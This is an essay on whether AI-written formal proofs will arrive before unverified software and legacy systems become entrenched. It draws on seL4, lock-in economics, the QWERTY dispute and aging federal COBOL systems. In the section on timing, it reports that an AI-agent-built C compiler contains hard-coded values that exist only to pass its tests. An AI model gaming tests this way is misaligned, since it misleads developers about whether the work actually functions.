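# Affordable software verification and the entrenchment of unverified software and AI systems

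## What verification promises and why its timing matters

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise description of what it must do, for every input the description covers. Most programmers instead rely on testing, which means running the program on some inputs and checking the results. Testing catches many faults, but only on the inputs somebody thought to try. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Amazon's DynamoDB database that extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing had missed. It also cites an estimate that software failures cost the United States $1.56 trillion in 2022.

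For decades, proving software correct cost so much that it was done only for a few small, critical programs. AI models can now write these proofs, and the price is falling quickly. But the same models also write unproved code much faster than people did, and companies and governments keep building that code into systems that will be hard to dismantle. Proofs may therefore become affordable only after the software that needs them is entrenched.

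### A proof about a few lines of C

Here is a small function in C, the language of most operating systems and much network software. It fetches one item from an array, a numbered row of values in memory.

```c
int get(int *a, int n, int i) {
    if (0 <= i && i < n) return a[i];
    return -1;
}
```

The caller supplies the array `a`, its length `n` and a position `i`. Positions start at 0, so the last one is n − 1. The `if` is a bounds check, so the function reads the array only when the position exists.

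A specification is the precise statement that a proof establishes. One specification for this function could be that if `a` points to n readable integers, then for every i the function reads nothing outside those integers and returns the integer at position i when 0 ≤ i < n and −1 otherwise.

The proof has two cases, one for each outcome of the `if`. When the condition holds, i is at least 0 and less than n, so position i lies inside the array and the function returns the value stored there. When it doesn't hold, the function returns −1 without touching the array. If the programmer had typed `i <= n` by mistake, the proof would fail, because it would need position n to lie inside an array that ends at n − 1. Tests could easily miss this mistake, because only i = n triggers it and reading one place past the end often returns a plausible number. Testing every input is impractical even for this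 function, because two 32-bit numbers make about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second.

Real proofs run to thousands of lines, and whoever writes them makes mistakes, so a small program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are two proof systems built around such a checker, called the kernel. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026), Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura wants a kernel of a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely. The checker also makes AI suitable for writing proofs. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann points out that a language model can hallucinate without doing harm, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again.

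Every proof relies on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved correct. For `get`, it includes the processor, the compiler that turns C into machine code, the mathematical model of C that the proof uses, and the checker. The guarantee also depends on the callers. If a caller passes n = 100 with a ten-item array, a correctly proved function can still read out of bounds, so someone must also prove that the callers pass valid arguments.

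Verification tools can have bugs too. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a 2026 essay, reports a test of five such tools using an AI model built for hacking. The test found confirmed soundness bugs (flaws that let a tool accept something false) in four of them, including Rocq. De Moura's remedy is to check the same proof with independently written kernels, so that a false theorem would have to get past all of them.

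Checking a proof with more kernels will not reveal a bad specification. If the specification for `get` had required only that the function read nothing outside the array, a function that always returns −1 would have passed. The fuller specification is also flawed, because a caller who receives −1 cannot tell whether the position was invalid or the array holds −1 there. The proof is still valid, but it does not establish that anyone wanted this behaviour.

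### Memory safety

Reading outside an array violates memory safety, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. C does not enforce this property. The expression `a[i]` means, roughly, "start at address a, move i places along, and read whatever is there". A C function that receives an array gets only the starting address, not the length, so there is no bounds check unless the programmer writes one. Memory faults can also occur without arrays. For instance, a program can keep using memory after giving it back to the system, when that memory may already hold something else.

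Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in 2014, was a missing bounds check. OpenSSL copied back the number of bytes stated in an incoming message without checking that the message was really that long, so the reply could include whatever data was next to the message in memory. De Moura notes that the bug survived two years of code review and cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars.

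The common claim that memory-safety faults make up about 70% of serious vulnerabilities in C and C++ code comes from counts at two companies. Microsoft engineers reported in 2019 that such faults accounted for about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year, and Google's Chromium team reported in 2020 roughly the same share among the serious security bugs in its browser. Both companies' codebases were largely C and C++, but people often drop that qualification when they repeat the figure. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on where verification is feasible, gives 70% as the share of all security vulnerabilities, which is more than those two counts can support. A website written in Python, for example, can leak data in many ways that involve no memory fault.

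Rust, a newer language, enforces memory safety except in code the programmer marks as unsafe. Galois, an American company that does formal-methods work for government and industry, uses Rust as its example of a simple specification in *Specifications Don't Exist*. The Rust compiler's borrow checker tracks which code may use which memory. When it accepts a program with no unsafe code, the programmer gets a guarantee against memory errors without writing a proof. This doesn't rule out other errors, so a memory-safe payroll program can still calculate wages incorrectly.

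### What proofs cost before AI

Stronger guarantees used to require specialists to write proofs by hand, and most of the numbers people still quote come from two projects of that period.

One is seL4, a microkernel, which is a minimal operating-system core that keeps programs apart from one another. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (*seL4*, 2009) proved that its C code behaves as an abstract specification requires. The proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, of which 7,500 were verified according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took about 20, which is usually shortened to 20 person-years for 10,000 lines. Of those 20, Klein and colleagues spent 9 on reusable tools and libraries and 11 on seL4 itself. They expected the proof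 for a second, similar kernel to take only 6 person-years.

Ordinary use of the kernel had revealed 16 defects in the C code before that stage of the proof began in earnest. The proof found another 144, many of them simple typing errors. After the first proof, one change to less than 5% of the code took about a person-year of re-proving because it broke properties that the rest of the proof relied on.

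CompCert, the other project, is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes. In *Verifying a compiler* (2011), its creator, Xavier Leroy, put the effort at 4 person-years and 50,000 lines of Coq. The Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*, a set of lecture slides, puts it at 6 person-years and about 100,000 lines by 2018. Airbus is among CompCert's users.

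For nearly everyone else, verification was not worth the cost. Kleppmann calculates that seL4 required 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of C. He argues that for most systems, the expected cost of bugs was lower than the cost of proving them absent, especially since users, not developers, bear most of the cost of bugs.

Large systems were even harder to verify by hand. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* infers from limited data that proof effort may grow with the square of code size. Linux has about 40 million lines, some 4,000 times as many as seL4, so by that rule its proof would take 16 million times as much work. The rule relies heavily on seL4 and could be very wrong, but verifying Linux by hand was impractical under any plausible rule.

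### Which comes first

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering, and that habit would soon be a bigger obstacle than technology. Two months later, de Moura's essay described how Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude rewrite the widely used compression library zlib as a Lean program. Claude then proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original, at every compression level, for any input under about a gigabyte. It had minimal human guidance and no special training in proof. Much larger proofs followed during 2026. By August, *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) described machine verification as essential to productivity at AI speed, but warned that AI had made proofs easier to produce without, by itself, making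 them easier to trust.

Still, the program that Claude proved correct was the new one in Lean. The countless devices went on running the C library.

Unproved code has been getting cheaper too. De Moura reports that AI was already writing 25–30% of new code at Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic used parallel AI agents to build a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. (An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a terminal.) The compiler can build a working Linux, but it has no proof, and de Moura complains that it contains hard-coded values that serve only to pass its tests. CompCert took six person-years, which suggests how much less work it took to produce unproved code than proved code in early 2026. Organisations are also handing work to the agents themselves, and nobody has a specification for an agent like the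 one for `get`.

Proofs and unproved software are both spreading, and which reaches the important systems first matters more if components become more expensive to prove or replace as they age. If the cost is the same after ten years of service as on the first day, the only loss from a late guarantee is the harm done in the meantime, which may be large but does end. But the cost could rise as other programs come to depend on a component's quirks and the people who understood it leave. Economists speak of lock-in when switching costs keep users on a product they would not choose afresh. Even a proof that costs almost nothing to produce is of little use if nobody can afford to install the software it covers.

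Some people think the opportunity to adopt verification is shrinking. De Moura warns that the gap between what AI writes and what anyone has verified will widen fast "unless verification scales with generation". Delay could hurt because, according to the Computing Research Association's report *Beyond Code* (2026), developers who no longer write the code lose track of the reasons behind its design and leave later teams with opaque codebases. One commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 post that doubts whether proofs can soon give strong protection against AI threats, called the situation a race between AI for safety and AI for unsafe capabilities. The commenter expected society to keep its insecure power-grid and railway controllers until a disaster forced a change, and wanted detailed plans for provably safe replacements to be ready by then. De Moura is more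 hopeful. He expects engineers to rebuild the critical software stack with proofs, layer by layer, and treats only the timing as uncertain.

Galois' *High Voltage* project is trying to verify software that is already in use. With the AI company Math, Inc. and funding from RAND, Galois is working on the handshake of WireGuard, which sets up encrypted connections for many private networks. The handshake is about 1,200 lines of code already running inside Linux, and the project hopes to cut the work of verifying it from person-years to person-days. Galois is using established tools in Rocq while Math, Inc. tries the same job in Lean, and if both fail they will publish an account of exactly what stopped them. Success would show that old code can still be verified, though 1,200 lines that implement a well-defined protocol are about as easy a target as deployed software offers. In *Specifications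 Don't Exist*, Galois predicts that once proofs take little work, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because most other software has no precise specification to verify it against and AI can't tell them what they want the software to do.

Adam Chlipala, a formal-methods researcher at MIT, doubts that the old code is worth worrying about. In *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time*, he argues that code will stop being scarce. Organisations will keep formal specifications and regenerate their programs from them whenever security practice or algorithms improve, for about what they now pay in software subscriptions. Entrenched code would then matter no more than old compiler output. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports a legacy-migration specialist's view that AI has already made porting an old system to a new platform cheap enough to be the first step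 every time. But Willison (2026), in *My comment on There's No Limit to How Bad Code Can Get*, has rarely seen a rewrite from scratch work, because the old system runs the core business and keeps changing while the new team tries to catch up. That objection assumes a long project, and it would lose much of its force if regeneration took a night. Chlipala thinks the tools may need a few more years to get there.

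## How technologies become hard to replace

Whether AI can simply regenerate the world's old code depends partly on why people keep technologies they would not choose today. Economists have debated this since the 1980s using the term path dependence, meaning that a present outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on the merits of the options. Their usual examples are typewriters and video recorders, but much of the reasoning applies to software.

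### Arthur's model of adoption

W. Brian Arthur, then an economist at Stanford, wrote the standard model of how technologies become hard to replace in 1983 and published it in 1989. Four leading journals rejected it over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes people replacing worn-out equipment one at a time. Each person picks one of two new technologies, A or B, and keeps it for good. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers. Half of the people are R-users, who prefer A on its merits, and half are S-users, who prefer B, and they arrive in random order.

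Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because experience exposes its faults and engineers fix them. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. Here is the model with some invented numbers:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R-user | 10 + 0.1 for each past adopter of A | 8 + 0.1 for each past adopter of B |
| S-user | 8 + 0.1 for each past adopter of A | 10 + 0.1 for each past adopter of B |

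If an R-user arrives first, A is worth 10 to them and B is worth 8, so they choose A. If an S-user comes next, A is worth 8.1 to that person and B is worth 10, so they choose B, and A and B have one user each. While the counts stay close, everyone follows their own taste, and A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like the winnings of someone betting on coin tosses.

If 121 people have adopted A and 100 have adopted B, then for the next S-user A is worth 8 + 12.1 = 20.1 and B is worth 10 + 10 = 20. The S-user takes A despite preferring B on its merits, and so does every later S-user, so A's lead keeps growing. The tipping point is a lead of more than (10 − 8)/0.1 = 20 adopters, by the formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, which restates the 1989 version. B attracts the R-users in the same way if it gets more than 20 ahead. The lead moves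 like a coin-tossing walk, so it always crosses one of these two thresholds eventually. With these numbers it takes 441 adopters on average, if people settle ties by their own taste.

From a level start, A and B are equally likely to win, and even an observer who knew everyone's tastes couldn't predict the winner. By the time A is 10 ahead, its chance of winning is 74%. Changing the outcome also costs more as the lead grows. When A leads by 30, a payment of just over 1 would bring each new S-user back to B, but when A leads by 100 it takes just over 8. Arthur concluded that timing matters enormously for policy under increasing returns and very little under diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power has diminishing returns because builders use the best dam sites first and each further dam costs more, so it shares the market with other sources of electricity.

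The winner can also be the worse technology. Liebowitz and Margolis criticise another of Arthur's examples of this in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. The first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and only 4 from B. B improves faster as more people adopt it, and beyond thirty adopters it is better than A. But no individual gains by adopting B first, so everyone chooses A. Verified software was in a similar position before AI. The seL4 team had to build many of its own tools, and few others wanted to fund that kind of early work.

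Arthur thought the most common real case was simpler than his model. People adopt a technology for sound reasons, and by the time conditions change, the users and the surrounding machinery have adapted to it. One of his examples was FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s, and C also fits the description.

### The QWERTY dispute

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the theory famous with the example of the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter because its typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Remington, the arms maker, took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rivals soon built typewriters without typebars, and one alternative layout, "Ideal", had a home row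 of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

David's explanation begins with touch typing, which developed on Remington machines. A typewriter was worth little to an office without a typist who knew its layout, so each person who learned QWERTY made QWERTY machines more useful, and each machine an office bought gave people more reason to learn QWERTY. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply by then, but typists couldn't easily relearn them, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY. Similarly, one software supplier can usually copy an old interface, quirks included, more easily than thousands of customers can change the programs that depend on it.

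David's argument depends on QWERTY being substantially worse than some alternative, and critics attacked this premise. He relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which supposedly showed that retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival keyboard paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They eventually tracked down the Navy report and described its flaws, both in that paper and in *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in *Reason* magazine.

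In the Navy study, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours, a gain of 75%, while 18 who trained further on QWERTY gained only 28%. But the report compared first and last test scores for the Dvorak group, and averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group, which shrank the measured QWERTY gain. According to Earle Strong, a professor who worked on typewriter standards, Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, had run the experiment himself. In Strong's own trial for the US government in the 1950s, ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak, and then improved more slowly than a matched group practising on QWERTY.

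That refutes the ten-day claim, but Dvorak may still be somewhat faster. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, sides with David and Arthur, and notes that studies Liebowitz and Margolis cited had found Dvorak 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster. An advantage of that size would hardly justify retraining an experienced typist. But beginners have nothing to unlearn, and they still choose QWERTY. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the field, infer that if typists type for a fifth of their working time and QWERTY slows them by 5%, using the same keyboard as everyone else must be worth at least 1% of their earnings. So either Dvorak isn't better, or a need for compatibility that seems fairly weak is enough to keep it from being adopted.

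Liebowitz and Margolis have a stronger counterexample in video recorders. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years, but VHS, which could record for longer, was outselling it by more than two to one by mid-1979, so an early lead isn't always decisive. Most households had not yet bought a recorder, though, so VHS could win without persuading many Betamax owners to switch. Laboratory evidence also supports the sceptics. A 2009 experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), found no case of a market staying with an inferior product. But laboratory markets lack the decades of accumulated equipment that old software has.

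### When lock-in is a mistake

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In first-degree path dependence, history matters but nobody loses by it, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life because they happened to start that way. In second-degree path dependence, people regret a choice but could not have known better when they made it. In third-degree path dependence, people fail to take a better option that was worth its full cost and that they could have known about, either at the time or later.

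Only the third degree is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare because anyone who can see the better option has a reason to bring it about, for example by buying the rights to it, subsidising the first users and charging later ones. This is their main objection to Arthur's model, in which nobody owns the technologies or looks ahead.

By their standard, most of today's unverified software was not a mistake. Few buyers would have paid for proofs when specialists wrote them by hand. Even after proofs become cheap, keeping old code may still be sensible, because a firm does well to keep old equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running a replacement.

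Still, third-degree lock-in looks more likely for software than for keyboards. Slow typing costs an employer money, so the employer has a reason to fix it. But users bear most of the cost of bugs, as Kleppmann observed, so the firm deciding whether to replace a program can ignore much of the benefit. There also isn't always an owner to subsidise the first users; seL4, for instance, is open source. Klemperer (2005) notes in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* that markets tend to favour technologies with a single owner, who can promote them strategically, over open ones.

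### When switching pays

Even a user who bears all the costs should switch only if the gain, discounted to the present, exceeds the switching cost. The statistician Cosma Shalizi states this rule in an online notebook, *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*. *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) lists the costs of learning a new product, the costs of the transaction, and artificial costs that sellers impose, for example by giving discounts to repeat customers. Moving to a new program usually involves at least the first two, plus a good deal of testing.

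In an example with invented figures, a factory's old control program costs $200,000 a year in failures and emergency repairs, all of which a verified replacement would prevent. At a discount rate of 10%, ten years of savings are worth about $1.23 million today and five years about $758,000. Switching costs $1.5 million, of which $600,000 is for writing and proving the new program and $900,000 is for testing it with the factory's machines, stopping production to install it and retraining the staff.

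The factory should therefore keep the old program, whether it has ten years left to run or five. If AI made the new program and its proof free, switching would still cost $900,000, which would be worth paying with ten years left but not with five. If testing and installation had cost $1.3 million, the factory should keep the old program in both cases, even if the new program and its proof were free.

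Waiting can also be rational. If the factory's managers expect switching to become $300,000 cheaper over the next year, waiting that year loses them $200,000 of savings but leaves them $100,000 better off overall. A rapid fall in the price of proofs could therefore temporarily delay some replacements, even as it makes them affordable.

Replacing a technology is harder when its users depend on one another. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of a railway, which gains from having the same track gauge as its neighbours. Farrell and Klemperer compare two ways of leaving such a standard. In a gradual switch, newcomers adopt the new technology while existing users keep the old one, so the first to adopt it lose compatibility with nearly everyone. In a coordinated switch, everyone moves at once and stays compatible, but somebody has to persuade, pay or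 compel the people who were content with what they had. Farrell and Klemperer cite a rule of thumb from Andy Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, that an incompatible improvement must be "ten times better" to succeed.

A large adopter can sometimes break the deadlock by moving first, because its choice changes what is worthwhile for everyone else. The other solution is to avoid the incompatibility with a drop-in replacement, which takes the place of an old component without changes to the programs that call it. Its users have little to learn and don't have to wait for others to switch, though they still have to test it.

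### Controlling a technology early or late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem regulators face in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Arthur advised governments to tilt the market at the outset, but only when they already know which outcome they want, and he admitted that the eventual value of a young technology is hard to judge.

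Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change, and by the time they are clear, it is hard to change. Old C code is an unusual case because programmers knew early on that C did not enforce memory safety. Most of them lacked an affordable alternative, and by the time one arrived, the code was everywhere. AI agents are closer to the dilemma Collingridge described because they still have no specification.

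### A simple model of the race

The model below uses invented rates to illustrate how much it matters if affordable proofs arrive a year late. The stock of unverified software grows at a rate g until proofs become affordable. After that, nobody adds to it, and it shrinks at the rate d + r, where d is the retirement rate (the share of the stock that owners scrap each year) and r is the retrofit rate (the share to which they add guarantees each year while it stays in use).

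One extra year of waiting multiplies the stock by e^g. To return to its earlier size, the stock must then shrink for t years, where e^g × e^(−(d + r)t) = 1. This gives

t = g / (d + r).

If g is 20%, d is 5% and nobody retrofits anything, one year of delay takes 4 years to undo. If owners retrofit 15% a year, it takes 1 year. (These are continuous rates. Compounding once a year gives about 3.6 and 0.8 years.) The delay itself adds another year, so every later milestone, such as falling to half of the original stock, comes five years late in the first case and two years late in the second.

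| Retrofit rate r | Years to undo one year of delay | Years for the stock to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 13.9 |
| 5% | 2 | 6.9 |
| 15% | 1 | 3.5 |
| 35% | 0.5 | 1.7 |

A retirement rate of 5% a year means that software lasts another 20 years on average, but this is a guess until checked against how long real systems stay in service. The retrofit rate, r, is even less certain, and disagreements about late guarantees are often disagreements about r. If Chlipala is right that organisations will soon regenerate their programs whenever they like, r might be 100% a year, and a year's delay would take about ten weeks to undo.

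Lock-in would lower the retrofit rate, r. This rate depends on how many owners find switching worthwhile, and that number may fall as other programs come to rely on the old code. If a year's delay lowered r from 15% to 10%, the stock would start out larger and take 4.6 years to halve instead of 3.5.

The formula for t also ignores the harm that unverified software does in the meantime, which no later proof can reverse. If harm is proportional to the stock, a one-year delay adds as much harm as the original stock would do in about 5.5 years without retrofitting, or 2.2 years with r at 15%. The model treats all software as equally important, so a puzzle game counts as much as a power-grid controller of the same size. The danger will fall faster than the stock if owners retrofit the most dangerous systems first, but more slowly if those systems are the hardest to interrupt, which seems quite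 likely for a power grid.

The most doubtful assumption is that people stop building unverified software once they can afford proofs. They might continue out of habit or because unproved code is cheap. If developers kept adding 20% a year to the stock of unverified software while owners retired 5% and retrofitted 15% with proofs, the stock would never shrink.

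## How long old software stays in critical infrastructure

The race model's retirement rate of 5% a year was a guess, and nobody keeps a census of software that could confirm it. The best records come from the US federal government, whose auditors regularly review its oldest computer systems.

### The oldest federal systems

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies for the three legacy systems each most needed to modernise. Legacy software is software still in use whose language, design or authors belong to an earlier period. GAO scored the 69 systems the agencies submitted on 16 attributes, including age, vendor support, security risk and running cost. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) lists the eleven worst-scoring systems but omits their names for security reasons.

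| Department or agency | Age in years | Outdated language | Planned completion of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 60 | Yes | No plan |
| Treasury (first system) | 59 | Yes | Dates for part of the work |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Yes | Dates for part of the work |
| Treasury (second system) | 51 | Yes | Dates for part of the work |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | No | December 2028 |
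| Agriculture | 41 | Yes | 2031 |
| Transportation | 31 | Yes | 2030 |
| Commerce | 30 | No | Dates for part of the work |
| Homeland Security | 30 | No | September 2026 |
| Energy | 25 | Yes | No plan |
| Interior | 23 | Yes | August 2027 |

Seven of the eleven systems have known security vulnerabilities. Both Treasury systems use COBOL, a business language from the late 1950s, and assembly language, in which programmers write the processor's instructions one by one.

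GAO chose these systems partly because they were old, so their ages are weak evidence of how long software usually lasts. Even if owners scrapped 5% of all systems every year, about one in twelve would still be running after fifty years. What happened to systems after GAO flagged them is more useful evidence. In June 2019 GAO named the ten most in need of modernisation, and by February 2025 agencies had finished three, a rate of about 6% a year. FedScoop identifies the three as projects at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense. Agencies expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and had no date for the last.

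The ten systems cost about $337 million a year to run, according to a GAO figure cited in *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems*, a blog post by mLogica, a company that sells migrations.

### Two agencies that run on COBOL

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, which dates from the 1960s and supplies data, directly or indirectly, to virtually every other IRS system. The IRS began replacing it in 2009. According to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025), the agency had spent $2 billion on the replacement by September 2024. It changed its plans several times, and one key milestone slipped from 2014 to 2023. In 2024 the IRS expected to finish in fiscal year 2028, nineteen years after it started. In March 2025 it paused all its modernisation programmes to reconsider its priorities.

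The project has overrun badly, but it has produced working software. The Treasury Department's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* reports that a new engine for processing individual taxes has been running since mid-2025. Engineers have also converted six of the runs that prepare transactions for the master file from old code to Java, a much more widely known language, and put them into service. Work on the runs that finalise accounts had not yet begun.

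The Social Security Administration had more than 60 million lines of COBOL in 2016 and had not substantially updated its core systems since the 1980s, according to Reader Supported News' *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months*, a repost of a WIRED story. In October 2017 the agency began a five-year plan to replace those systems. Nearly two years after the plan should have ended, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Legacy Systems Modernization and Movement to Cloud Services* (2024) found that the agency had no approved strategy for replacing or retiring legacy systems and no adequate process for identifying them.

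### Controllers, medical devices and aircraft

Software inside equipment usually stays as long as the equipment does. The US standards institute NIST puts the life of industrial control system components at 10 to 15 years in its guide to securing those systems, compared with three to five years for office technology. Some plants keep controllers for 20 years or more. The FBI warned in 2022 that medical hardware often remains in use for 10 to 30 years, while manufacturers may support its software for a much shorter time. Airliners commonly fly for 25 to 30 years and keep much of their avionics (onboard electronics) for that time. In 2020, some Boeing 747-400s still received navigation updates on floppy disks.

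### Why owners keep old systems

Much of what an old program does is written down only in its code. Suppose an old COBOL program charges 3.75% on $10.00, which comes to 37.5 cents. COBOL drops the extra digit unless the programmer specifies rounding, so the program charges 37 cents. A Java replacement that rounds halves up charges 38. The original programmer may have chosen to drop the half cent or may never have thought about it, and nobody can tell which from the code. A one-cent change to the account of each of the IRS's 163 million taxpayers would add up to $1.63 million.

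COBOL also comes in many versions, because each vendor added its own extensions. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* quotes compiler developers who warn that a compiler for the pure 1985 standard would reject most existing COBOL. A proof about COBOL code would require a mathematical definition of the language. Researchers in the 1990s tried to write one but acknowledged that it applied to only 40% of the language.

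In regulated industries, even a small software change can be expensive. When an aircraft manufacturer changes certified flight software, it has to work out what else the change could affect, repeat the relevant tests and satisfy the aviation authority. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration says that routine security patches generally don't need its approval beforehand. But a complete rewrite changes all of the code, so moving a device's software to a safer language may cost more to certify than years of small patches to the unsafe version.

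Some systems can hardly ever stop. The IRS plan puts the availability of the agency's central computers at between 99.99% and 99.999%, which allows 5 to 53 minutes of downtime a year. The tax filing season further limits when the agency can switch systems. The IRS considered moving to its new tax engine before the 2025 filing season but decided to wait until afterwards, at a cost of up to $70 million, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). Waiting was probably sensible, since a failed switch mid-season could have delayed millions of refunds.

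When vendors go out of business or drop old products, nobody supplies repairs. The Environmental Protection Agency's system on the GAO list runs on hardware that the manufacturers no longer support, and it has known vulnerabilities that the agency can't fix without modernising the system. Owners also fall behind on updates for products that vendors still support. Nextgov's *IRS not capturing the true cost of its legacy IT footprint* (2023) reports that about 23% of the IRS's software counted as legacy, and about a third of that was four or more updates behind the current version.

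According to the Treasury Department, new IRS staff increasingly don't know the old programming languages, and the employees who do are eligible to retire. The plan treats this as a main reason to replace the master file, but having fewer people who can explain the old code also makes it harder to replace. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and that more than 4,000 hires in 2026 left its headcount mostly unchanged.

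Replacing an old system also raises costs before it lowers them, because an agency must keep paying for the old system until the new one takes over. The federal government already spends over $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80% of it on running and maintaining existing systems. "We've been kicking this can down the road," GAO's Kevin Walsh said in a GAO podcast (2025). Congress created a fund to help with the upfront cost, and by June 2025 the fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects. Eleven of them had saved a combined $13.5 million, although 24 expected to save $1.06 billion eventually, according to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026).

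Lack of money doesn't fully explain why old systems stay in use. In fiscal year 2024 the IRS spent $512 million less on its modernisation programmes than it had planned. The following year it spent about $194 million on developing its tax-account systems and $98 million on maintaining them, whereas federal agencies usually spend more on maintenance than development. Managers also have good reason to fear a large replacement project. GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025) notes that for decades federal technology projects have too often failed or overrun while contributing little to agencies' work.

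### Migrations that people had to make

Owners have occasionally changed old software much faster. Before 2000, many programs stored years as two digits and would have read "00" as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that American government and business would spend about $100 billion on the problem. Nobody could postpone the deadline, and each owner could see what would break in its own systems.

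But much of that money went on repairing old programs, not replacing them. A common repair, called windowing, kept two-digit years and had the program read, say, 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. In the race model, the year 2000 problem raised the retrofit rate for a few years and probably lowered the retirement rate afterwards, because owners had just paid to keep their old code working.

Websites used a mathematical function called SHA-1 in the certificates that prove their identity, until it was replaced. Researchers published an attack on it in 2005, yet most certificates still relied on it in 2014, when Google announced that its Chrome browser would phase it out. By early 2017 the main browsers were rejecting SHA-1 certificates. Websites that didn't switch would have lost visitors, and switching was easy because certificates expire every few years anyway. Equipment was harder to change. In 2016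 the payments company Worldpay had to ask for an exception to get new SHA-1 certificates, because thousands of its card terminals couldn't handle the newer kind.

Browser makers used the same power to phase out two old versions of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. They announced the plan together in October 2018, and most had dropped support for both versions by the end of 2020.

No one enforced the switch to IPv6, a new system of internet addresses. Engineers published it in 1995 because the old system was going to run out of addresses, but thirty years later only about half of Google's users were connecting through it. The first networks to adopt IPv6 still needed the old system to reach everyone else, a weakness Farrell and Klemperer identify in gradual switches. Network operators also learned to share old addresses among many customers, which made the switch less urgent.

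A single organisation can enforce the retirement of its own old systems. The US Navy acknowledged in 2020 that it had spent billions maintaining outdated financial systems and began consolidating them. It has since shut down at least 11, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Navy to Address Gaps in Navy Financial System Migration*. Closing duplicate systems is easier than rewriting one like the master file, which no other system is ready to replace.

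### What AI has done for COBOL so far

AI models can now translate a good deal of COBOL. In *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, Smith (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest models mostly passed the company's own migration tests in October 2026, but argues that the real test is preserving business rules, exact arithmetic and behaviour in daily operation. An error like the half-cent example would be easy to make and hard to notice.

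Agencies' own accounts are more modest. The IRS plan credits AI tools with improving the performance of the master file's Java code, but not with the conversion itself. Engineers elsewhere use AI to explain old COBOL and write the missing documentation, according to Slashdot's *AI Tackles Aging COBOL Systems as Legacy Code Expertise Dwindles*, a summary of a Bloomberg report from April 2025. That could help with both undocumented behaviour and staff retirements.

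The same report describes the Social Security Administration's plan to spend three years and $1 billion upgrading its COBOL with AI. A whistleblower described a much faster plan to replace the code within weeks or months. Democrats on the House Oversight Committee asked the agency's watchdog to investigate whether rushing the work could disrupt payments to more than 70 million people (Insurance Journal, 2025). The article added that AI models could invent answers, so experienced engineers would have to oversee the work for the foreseeable future.

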